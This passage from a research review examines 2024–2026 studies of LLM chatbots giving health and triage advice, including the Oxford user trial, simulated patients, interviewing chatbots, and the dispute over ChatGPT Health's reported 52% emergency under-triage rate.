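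Every group saw the standard disclaimer, so the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer had any effect. Zhou and colleagues measured trust and confidence but did not test whether participants would accept wrong advice. Whether disclaimers change behaviour is therefore still unknown. To find out, researchers would need to give people right and wrong advice, randomly assign whether it carries a disclaimer, and record who changes their decision.

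Even a disclaimer that changed behaviour could do more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot contradicts 100 people and is right in 80 of those cases. If a warning reduces the share who accept its advice from 70% to 50%, whether the advice is right or wrong, it prevents four people from switching to a wrong answer and 16 from switching to a right one. A warning that lowers trust in right and wrong advice equally only helps if the chatbot is wrong more often than the people it contradicts. Otherwise, the warning has to help people recognize which advice is wrong.

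In the physicians' study, when participants judged that a cited source supported the LLM's answer, under-reliance fell from 66% to 23%, but over-reliance rose from 8% to 65%. The physicians made that judgment themselves, and those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Even so, the citations they found supportive did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

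## Chatbots tested with members of the public, 2024 to 2026

In most of the experiments on reliance, participants read a finished answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom also has to decide what to tell it, which heavily affects the answer. A symptom checker asks its own questions and ends by recommending a level of care. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT let people ask anything in their own words, and may reply with a diagnosis, reassurance, a list of tips or a question. Their makers did not build them for a particular medical purpose. The makers also often replace the underlying model without users noticing, so test results can go out of date faster than they do for an app with numbered versions.

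According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites an American survey in which 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned personal symptoms or a condition.

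### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide which health service they need. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. They had to choose a health service and name every medical condition they considered relevant to that choice.

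The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

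The scenarios covered common conditions, from a cold and hay fever to gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, with some irrelevant details so that participants had to work out what mattered.

Three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right disposition, which could be self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider. The researchers merged the four lists and counted a response as correct if it named at least one condition on the merged list. They had written the scenarios for the trial, so the scenarios could not have been in the LLMs' training data. But the cases were probably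 clearer than many real complaints, because the doctors had revised them until they agreed.

The researchers also gave each LLM the full scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly, 600 times in all.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: LLM alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Relevant condition: mentioned in the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
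| Relevant condition: participant's answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 47% |
| Right disposition: LLM alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Right disposition: participant's answer | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | No significant difference |

On average, the LLMs alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using them did much worse at naming conditions and somewhat worse at choosing dispositions. The control group's 47% comes from The Decoder. Bean and colleagues calculate that the control group had 1.76 times the LLM users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The abstract says the LLM users were "no better than the control group" on both measures, which understates how much worse they did at naming conditions.

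Across all four groups, 43% of dispositions were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate urgency. Since the control group could use the internet, the equal scores mean that a chatbot was about as useful as a web search for choosing where to go. The trial had no group without any help, so the scores don't show that the chatbot was useless.

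Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to family or friends for medical purposes, even though they chose the right level of care no more often.

### Where the right answers were lost

The trial was close to a matched comparison, because the same LLMs handled the same ten cases with and without a human in between. Given the full case, the LLMs named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, and only about a third of the participants included one in their final answer.

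The drop from 94.9% to 69% fits the definition of distribution shift, because the LLMs received participants' partial accounts instead of complete ones. But missing information may not explain the whole drop, because the questions also changed. In the direct test, the researchers asked for all relevant conditions and required only one match, so a long list improved an LLM's chances. A participant might ask only what to do, and a chatbot could answer that without naming any condition.

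To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of LLM and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information. Seven of those 16 participants later mentioned more symptoms, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. In one gallstones case, the participant reported severe stomach pain but not its exact location or how often it came back, and Command R+ suggested indigestion.

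The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that user error seemed to cause mistakes about half the time. That probably refers to the 16 of 30 conversations that began with an incomplete message, but some of those may still have ended well. "User error" is also a harsh term for not knowing which details a doctor would want. Bean told the newspaper that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

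The chatbots also made mistakes. In two cases, a chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a minor detail in the participant's message, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in Britain. Some participants corrected such errors. In a kidney stone case, Llama 3 first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

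In the most widely reported example, two participants given the haemorrhage scenario used GPT-4o. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other reported the same stiff neck and trouble with light, but wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised this person to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance.

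There was a medical reason for GPT-4o's two answers to differ, although Bean and colleagues present them as an extreme case of inconsistency between very similar messages. Only the second participant mentioned a sudden start, which is one of the main signs of this kind of bleeding. The first answer was still unsafe, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. The scenario included how the headache began, so the first participant could have told GPT-4o if asked. Sending the same message many times would better test whether GPT-4o was inconsistent.

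The larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, because about half of the participants whose chats contained one left it out of their answer. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than random picks from the chatbot's list.

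Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two chatbots, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The differences between the three groups of users were small and may be due to chance, but better suggestions from a chatbot did not guarantee that its users would give better answers. Some participants gave reasons for trusting the chatbot that had little to do with medicine, such as that it had "seemed pretty confident".

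This second loss resembles under-reliance, but nobody can calculate an under-reliance rate because participants did not give their own judgement before the chat. It is not distribution shift, because the chatbot had already named the right condition.

Poor communication explains much less of the error in dispositions. The LLMs alone were right in 56.3% of cases, so participants who passed on every detail and always took the LLM's choice would still have been wrong about 44% of the time, compared with the 57% observed. With Llama 3, the gap between the LLM alone and its users was small enough to be due to chance. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, told the New York Times that LLMs probably have difficulty judging urgency because they are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports, and get little exposure to the decisions doctors learn to make in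 practice.

The headline drop, from 94.9% for the LLMs alone to 34.5% with users, is therefore for recognizing conditions. For triage, the drop was from 56% to about 43%, so these LLMs were weak at it even without users.

### Exam questions as a predictor

Developers often test medical LLMs on exam questions, so Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores predict how accurate people are when they use the LLMs. They searched MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, and selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. For each LLM and scenario, they compared the LLM's exam score with participants' accuracy.

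The LLMs usually scored above 60% on the exam, roughly the pass mark for a human. Their exam scores exceeded participants' accuracy on conditions in all 30 combinations of LLM and scenario, and on dispositions in 26. In several combinations, the LLM scored above 80% on the exam while participants' accuracy was below 20%. Exam scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

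Exam questions leave out both steps at which correct answers were lost in the trial. The question already contains the relevant facts, as in Babylon's 2018 test, and nobody has to interpret the answer. Exams also measure a different skill, since an LLM that can identify gallstones from a list of options may not correctly judge whether the patient needs an emergency department or an urgent appointment.

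The lack of correlation between exam scores and users' results is weaker evidence than the gap between them. Only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten the brain haemorrhage, so a single question could change an LLM's score on those topics by 10 to 17 points. With such imprecise scores for only ten scenarios, even a fairly strong relationship could be hard to see. The results show that an LLM can score high on exam questions while its users get very poor results, but they don't show that medical knowledge makes no difference.

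### Simulated patients as a predictor

A simulated patient is an LLM that plays the part of a person seeking advice. It seems a better test than an exam because it involves a conversation. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. In each run, they gave it a scenario, told it to use everyday language and keep its messages fairly short, and had it consult one of the three LLMs before answering the two questions. Ten runs of each combination of scenario and LLM produced 300 conversations.

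| | LLM alone | Simulated patients | Human participants using LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | 34.5% or less |
| Chose the right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | 44.2% or less |

The simulation reproduced some of the loss on conditions but none of the loss on dispositions. It also greatly understated how much people differ. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients were right about the disposition in every run or in none. Ten runs of the same simulated patient were more like one person repeating the task than ten people attempting it.

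The simulation was also poor at identifying the scenarios in which people would do well. If it had predicted human results perfectly, human accuracy would have been ten percentage points higher on scenarios where simulated accuracy was ten points higher. The actual increase was only two to three points for dispositions, and there was no relationship for conditions.

GPT-4o can identify which symptoms matter medically, even when prompted to act as though it can't. It may mention that a headache was sudden because that detail is important, whereas a person who doesn't know this might leave it out. The prompt also prohibited new symptoms, which kept the cases comparable but excluded the misleading symptoms that real people mention.

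Developers can make simulated patients less helpful. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) modified an existing simulator so that its patients described their symptoms more vaguely, diagnosed themselves or mixed relevant details with irrelevant talk. Clinicians found the new behaviour more realistic, but a conversation that looks realistic to a clinician may not predict how often people will reach the right decision.

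Simulated users are still common in tests of health chatbots. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test several services, including a diabetes and lifestyle coach in Kenya and a hearing-health service in South Africa. In some of the Kenyan scenarios, the user mentions an emergency symptom during a routine question about diet or exercise. Simulation is sensible here because researchers can't wait for a real user to mention chest pain. They can find and fix cases where the chatbot misses the emergency, but they can't learn from these tests whether a real person would mention the symptom or act on the answer.

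### Objections to the Oxford trial

The most obvious limitation is the age of the LLMs tested. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the tested model and that its current models were significantly better at answering health questions. It cited internal data showing fewer errors in potentially urgent situations, and said that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance.

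Newer models could plausibly help with both problems. One that judges urgency better would give better advice, and one that asks good questions would recover some of the missing information. However, the LLMs' knowledge of conditions was already close to perfect in the direct test, so more of it could hardly have improved the participants' answers. Those answers would have to improve through changes in how the chatbot questions people and presents its conclusions.

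Another objection is that participants were acting out invented cases. Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A patient with gallstones can feel where the pain is, while a participant has to find it in a paragraph and decide to type it. Patients also have a stronger reason to persist than someone earning £2.25. But participants, like laypeople in the vignette tests, had the advantage of a clear summary to read while calm, so the role-play could have made the results either better or worse than in real life.

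But acting affected all four groups, so it can't easily explain why the control group did better at identifying conditions, unless it handicapped chatbot users in particular. That is possible, because a chatbot needs a personal account of the symptoms, while a search engine can work with a few keywords copied from the scenario.

The researchers had to replace 98 of the trial's participants because GPT-4o or Llama 3 failed to respond, and they changed their rule for ending data collection as a result. Another 101 people dropped out after the initial survey, in similar numbers from each group, so neither problem seems likely to have caused the main result. A bigger limitation is that the trial used only ten scenarios. The 600 responses per group give a precise average for those ten cases, but a different ten might have produced a noticeably different average.

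The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, went further than the evidence. It warned of risks to "real users seeking help with their own medical symptoms", but no such users took part in the trial. Payne, a general practitioner, said that asking an LLM about symptoms can be dangerous. The advice to rest in a dark room with a possible brain haemorrhage was dangerous, but the control group chose the wrong service as often as the chatbot users did. The trial provides no evidence that people would have made safer choices by searching the web.

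In the earlier Berlin trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants saw ChatGPT's answer to the full case, so no symptoms were left out, yet their decisions did not improve. This supports the view that the chatbots' poor judgement of urgency was a major problem in 2024, in addition to the difficulty of conversation. The two trials can't show how much each problem contributed, because their cases, countries and levels of care differed.

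### Chatbots that ask questions

Google researchers have since tested whether a chatbot does better when it interviews the user. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues built a "Wayfinding AI", a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash tuned to ask for relevant details. In a blinded comparison, 130 Americans discussed a health question of their own with both this version and the ordinary one, in random order.

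Of the ordinary Gemini's first replies, 90.1% contained no questions, while 87.7% of the Wayfinding version's contained at least one specific question. Conversations about the cause of a symptom were longer with the Wayfinding version, at 5.0 turns against 3.3. Participants preferred it for helpfulness, relevance of its questions, understanding of their goals and fit with their situation, but had no clear preference about which one to use in future.

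In an earlier round of interviews, only one of ten participants directly answered a prototype's questions, which appeared in the middle or at the end of long replies. Some participants hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues then moved the answer to a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation. OpenAI's sixfold increase in follow-up questions will help only if people answer them.

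The Google comparison measured satisfaction, not accuracy. The two versions also differed in layout, so the preference may be partly for the two-column screen.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy in people with real symptoms. From June 2025 to April 2026, the researchers offered an experimental chatbot to American users of Google's Fitbit app, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. The basic version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and let the user lead, much as in an ordinary chat. Two versions covered the standard questions doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and the other two chose their own questions.

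After the chat, participants could report a diagnosis from a health professional. Those who had not yet seen a professional received a reminder two weeks later. Of the 13,917 participants, 1,228 supplied a usable diagnosis. The chatbot counted as correct if that diagnosis was among the five conditions it ranked most likely.

All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the basic one, by about 28% on average. The two versions with standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the improvement over the basic version is good evidence that an interview helps a chatbot diagnose real complaints. It also supports the view that ordinary chats lose accuracy because people leave things out.

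Breda and colleagues also compared the chatbot with doctors. For 517 conversations, two of three family physicians each read the chat, with the chatbot's diagnoses removed, and listed five possible conditions. The third physician assessed all three lists without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's list included the reported diagnosis significantly more often than the doctors' lists did (odds ratio 2.56), and the assessor ranked it best in more than half of cases, compared with the third expected by chance.

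This is a strong result for the chatbot's ability to interpret what laypeople write. It doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a consultation, because the doctors could not ask their own questions, examine the patient or look anything up. The doctors' lists were about as accurate as the chatbot's when the doctors felt confident, but less accurate when they did not. Breda and colleagues suggest that the model may partly be choosing the most common illnesses that fit the symptoms. That works well for everyday complaints, but for triage it matters more whether the list includes a rare emergency.

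The researchers also removed some of the hardest conversations before measuring accuracy. They excluded chats in which the user wrote fewer than ten words, and used Gemini to filter out those with too little information for any diagnosis. The Oxford trial's first problem would be worst in these conversations. If the filter removed more of them from the basic version, the benefit of interviewing could be even larger than measured, but the overall figure of 72% to 78% would still overstate accuracy in ordinary use.

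Some participants already had a diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which may have made their accounts clearer or more complete. The diagnoses were also self-reported, and participants may have misunderstood or misremembered what their doctor said. Accuracy was similar, at 72.6%, in a further sample of 1,509 people from a general survey panel. These people had described their symptoms in a structured questionnaire, so the result supports the accuracy of the chatbot's diagnoses in a wider population but not its ability to interview people.

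The Fitbit and Oxford results are compatible, although they appear to conflict. The Fitbit accuracy figure measures what the chatbot put on the screen, so the closest Oxford figure is the 69% of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, not the third of participants who named one. The two percentages come from different cases and scoring rules, so the small gap between them is little evidence of progress. In about half of the Oxford conversations where the chatbot suggested a relevant condition, the participant did not go on to name one. Breda and colleagues did not ask people after the chat what they thought was wrong or where they planned to seek care, so their study cannot show whether an interview prevents this.

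## The dispute over ChatGPT Health's emergency advice, 2026

The most widely publicized chatbot test of 2026 returned to written vignettes and involved no users. It examined ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI launched it on January 7, at first to a small group of early users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But it also reports that more than 260 physicians helped shape the product's answers, including how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician, which is a form of triage.

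Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its emergency advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They reported that the product under-triaged 52% of emergencies. A group in Sydney has since tried to reproduce the figure.

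### 960 answers from 30 scenarios

The Mount Sinai team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. The team then made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, changing the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. They entered each of the 960 prompts in a new conversation.

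ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three doctors on the team had independently chosen the right level for each vignette, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The published rates for emergencies and minor complaints come from the other half.

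| Correct level | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 4 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |
| Two levels accepted | 15 | 480 | 96% | 1% | 3% |

About 81% of the answers were acceptable, and the errors were concentrated in the least and most urgent cases. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% of the home-care cases when it had objective data and 95% when it had only symptoms and history, which is usually all that a person at home can provide.

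Some of that over-triage is hard to call a failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues' breakdown by specialty implies that 31 of the 83 over-triaged answers concerned a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and another 19 concerned a person with blood in the urine after exercise. The three doctors thought both patients could stay at home, but many people would want a doctor to check either symptom.

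In 35 of 160 answers, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department for patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot sent no patients without an emergency to the emergency room, but that is true of the milder cases at most.

### What the 52% consists of

The 52% is 33 of 64 answers. All 64 came from four vignettes about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that mostly affects people with type 1 diabetes.

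| Under-triaged answers | With objective data | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Without it, the error rate would be 5 of 32, or 16%. The 16 variants of each vignette also share nearly all their text, so a chatbot that misjudges one is likely to misjudge most of the others. This makes the effective sample of emergencies closer to four cases than to 64. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the product had not really been tested 960 times if the variations hardly affected its answers.

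During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Including these cases would lower the under-triage rate for emergencies from 52% to 17%. The researchers kept them separate, arguing that the product recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how the illness is likely to develop. That may be right, but they tested only two conditions of the second kind, and ChatGPT Health usually got one of them right. They also ran the added cases on January 27, more than two weeks after the main test, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model.

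The asthma patient is a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with objective data, the oxygen level is 93% to 94%, the patient can breathe out at only 62% of their best rate, and blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. The researchers interpret this combination as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs, then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and chose C. In the ketoacidosis case, it named the condition correctly but sometimes said a mild form could wait. In all 33 errors, it chose C instead of D.

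### The same cases in four formats

The Mount Sinai team's prompt resembled an exam question. The team told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message, give a short explanation, pick one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. ChatGPT Health had to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney suspected that this format had caused many of the errors. One of them was Enrico Coiera, who had criticized Babylon's test in 2018. The first version of their study, from March 2026, used 17 of their own scenarios. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to 25 of 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across all the scenarios, five models averaged 64%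 with the exam-style prompt and 70% with messages written like a patient's. The group concluded that natural conversation restored the models' performance.

They withdrew that claim in the October 2026 version. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 original vignettes, without the race, relative and access variations, in four formats. The first was the original prompt. The second kept its wording but removed the answer instructions, so the models replied freely. The third rewrote the vignette in a patient's words, without adding or removing facts, and again allowed free replies. The fourth used this rewritten version but required a single letter. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency.

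Two LLMs converted the free-text answers to letters. The table gives a range where their counts differ.

| | Original prompt | Original wording, free text | Patient wording, free text | Patient wording, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | 81.8% | 80.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Under-triage, four emergencies | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |
| Chose emergency care: ketoacidosis, with data | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
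| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 to 5 of 6 | 3 to 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with data | 12 of 12 | 5 to 6 of 6 | 7 to 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Patient wording did not reduce accuracy when the models had to answer with a letter, and free-text answers hardly affected it with the original wording. Only the combination of patient wording and free-text answers lowered accuracy noticeably, by about three points. On the four emergencies, however, the answer format could triple the error rate.

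This replication gave each of the six models the same facts in every format, so its comparison of formats is matched. But its emergency rates come from the same four vignettes as the 52% figure, so they are no better as estimates for emergencies in general. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the free-text answers, and their counts sometimes differed widely. Of the same six free-text answers about ketoacidosis without data, one judge counted one as recommending emergency care and the other counted five.

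The earlier asthma result may have reversed because the Sydney group had written its own asthma case, which differed from Mount Sinai's. The group's first comparison had also removed both the answer format and a system prompt (general instructions to the model), and one set of its patient messages left out measurements. Changing the format can thus raise or lower a score, depending on the case and the model.

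### Advice to be seen today

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage on the four emergencies was scored C, and none lower. For ketoacidosis without data, the models typically wrote that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. For asthma without data, the usual advice was to be seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

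The four-letter scale has no level for same-day care. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if the patient got worse, so they rounded same-day care down to C. When the models had to choose a letter for the ketoacidosis case, they always chose D. They may have assessed the case much the same way both times and rounded up to D when they had to choose a letter. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the letters and the free-text answers came from separate runs, so the format may also have changed what the models recommended.

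Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care conditional on information the model had not been given, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. These percentages come from keyword searches, not from people reading the answers. Conditional advice can be as safe as a plain D if the patient does the check and acts on the result, but it gives the patient more to do. Participants in the Oxford trial often failed to use correct information from a chatbot, so some people might remember "see a doctor today" and forget the ketone test. The replication had no patients, so it can't show how often that would happen.

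In a related paper, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the format effect inside three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a vignette was an emergency. While the model was processing the case, the classifier's AUC was between 0.95 and 1.00 whether or not a letter was required. By the time the model picked its letter, the signal was weaker in all three models and absent in one. This suggests that the models represented the urgency of the case equally well in both formats, and that the difference arose when they had to answer. The evidence is only correlational, however, and when the researchers altered the internal features linked to the format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed.

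The smallest of these models scored 72% when it answered in free text and 55% when it answered with a letter, while a larger model from the same family scored 72% in free text and 82% with letters. Shuffling which letter stood for which level of care raised the smallest model's score from 55% to 70% without changing the medical content.

Other instructions can matter just as much. In a preliminary test, the Sydney group told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs care. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90%, up from 87% when it only had to give a letter, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 82% to 67%. The group ran each model only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

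### Disagreement over the correct label

Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send such a patient to the emergency department, according to a repost in Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026). The three Mount Sinai doctors agreed with each other very closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

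High agreement among three colleagues doesn't show that other doctors would agree with them. All three worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. The doctor who checked answers for the Sydney group, without knowing the judges' labels, disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. This doctor also reviewed one sampled free-text answer about asthma and one about ketoacidosis, both for the versions without data, and considered a C appropriate and the advice safe in both.

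The wider check covered 24 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones. In a closer look at 15 contested answers, the doctor's reading of the model's recommendation always matched that of at least one LLM judge. But the doctor's own choice of care fell within Mount Sinai's accepted range in only 6 cases. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what care the patient needed rather than what the chatbot had recommended. These results come from one doctor, who also co-wrote the replication, and a sample of hard cases exaggerates how often doctors disagree.

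The Mount Sinai team allowed for disagreement on other conditions, accepting either C or D for appendicitis and for bleeding in the upper gut. If it had done the same for asthma, the reported under-triage rate for the same ChatGPT Health answers would have been 16% instead of 52%.

A further problem is that the team made the versions without data by removing the measurements but kept the same answer as correct. A patient who has had type 1 diabetes for years would normally own a glucose meter, so telling that patient to take a reading is sensible, but the test allowed no follow-up. This is a more specific form of the older complaint that vignettes don't match what patients know.

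### The authors' case and OpenAI's response

During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues said they had kept the prompt's wording fixed to isolate the effect of a patient's race or a relative's remark, and had asked for answers as letters to make them easy to score. They acknowledged that they had tested no other wording and listed the forced choice as a limitation. They also argued that emergencies were within the product's scope, because OpenAI's own set of test conversations, HealthBench, includes emergency referral, and because some people will ask about emergencies whatever the product is for.

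They argued that 52% is probably a lower bound on the real error rate, because actual users give less complete information than a vignette does. Participants in the Oxford trial did leave out important symptoms. But in Mount Sinai's ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health made five errors when it had laboratory results and none when it had only symptoms. Real users can also answer follow-up questions. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 52%.

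OpenAI objected that the test did not resemble how people use the product. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people had access, and that it was still working on safety before a wider release. The objection to the test's format is fair, and the replication supports it, but it doesn't show that the product gives good advice in realistic conversations. In Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns*, a researcher named Ruani replied that a plausible risk of harm is enough to justify stronger safeguards, even if the evidence comes from a simulation.

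OpenAI was right that few people had access to ChatGPT Health. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai's press release for the study, said about 40 million people were using it every day. But that figure was for people asking health questions anywhere in ChatGPT, and Axios had published it in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) two days before ChatGPT Health existed.

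### What holds up

The Sydney group did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, so its results can't show that the product's emergency advice was better than reported. In Mount Sinai's data, ChatGPT Health was 80.0% accurate on the 60 vignettes without the added variations, close to the six models' 81.8%. It made one error on the four emergencies, where the six models averaged a 17% error rate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think their own figure should be compared with this one in four, not with the 52%.

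That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look more accurate than it was. For asthma without data, it chose D in only one of the 16 variants, which happened to be the one in the comparison. Overall, it got 28 of its 32 asthma answers wrong.

The asthma case with objective data is the clearest remaining sign of a weakness in the product. With the original prompt, all six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. The answer format was identical, so it alone can't explain the difference. ChatGPT Health may have run on a less capable model, since Mount Sinai's log lists a version of GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's special instructions for the product may also have contributed. The asthma case without objective data is much weaker evidence, because the other models usually chose C as well and the correct answer is in dispute.

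Some evidence also suggests that a remark from a friend or relative can change the advice. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual recommendation in 3% of answers without such a remark and 13% with one. Of the 40 changed answers across both groups, 21 were less urgent, so the remarks did not consistently make the advice less urgent. At most three answers fell below the range the doctors accepted. In the vignettes with a single correct answer, the remarks had no clear effect on under-triage.

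Reassurance had a stronger effect on Claude Opus 4.6. When the Sydney group gave it the original ketoacidosis prompts without data, it chose emergency care in all eight variants that lacked a reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight that included it. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time. Reassurance can therefore sway some models, though not all, even when the correct answer is clear.

The finding about suicide alerts doesn't depend on how anyone converts advice into letters. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline when a user may be at risk. In the original test, one vignette about suicidal thoughts triggered the banner in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, though those results have no bearing on the danger. The researchers then widened the test to 14 vignettes, made up of seven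 scenarios, each with and without objective data. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers, and ten of the vignettes never triggered it.

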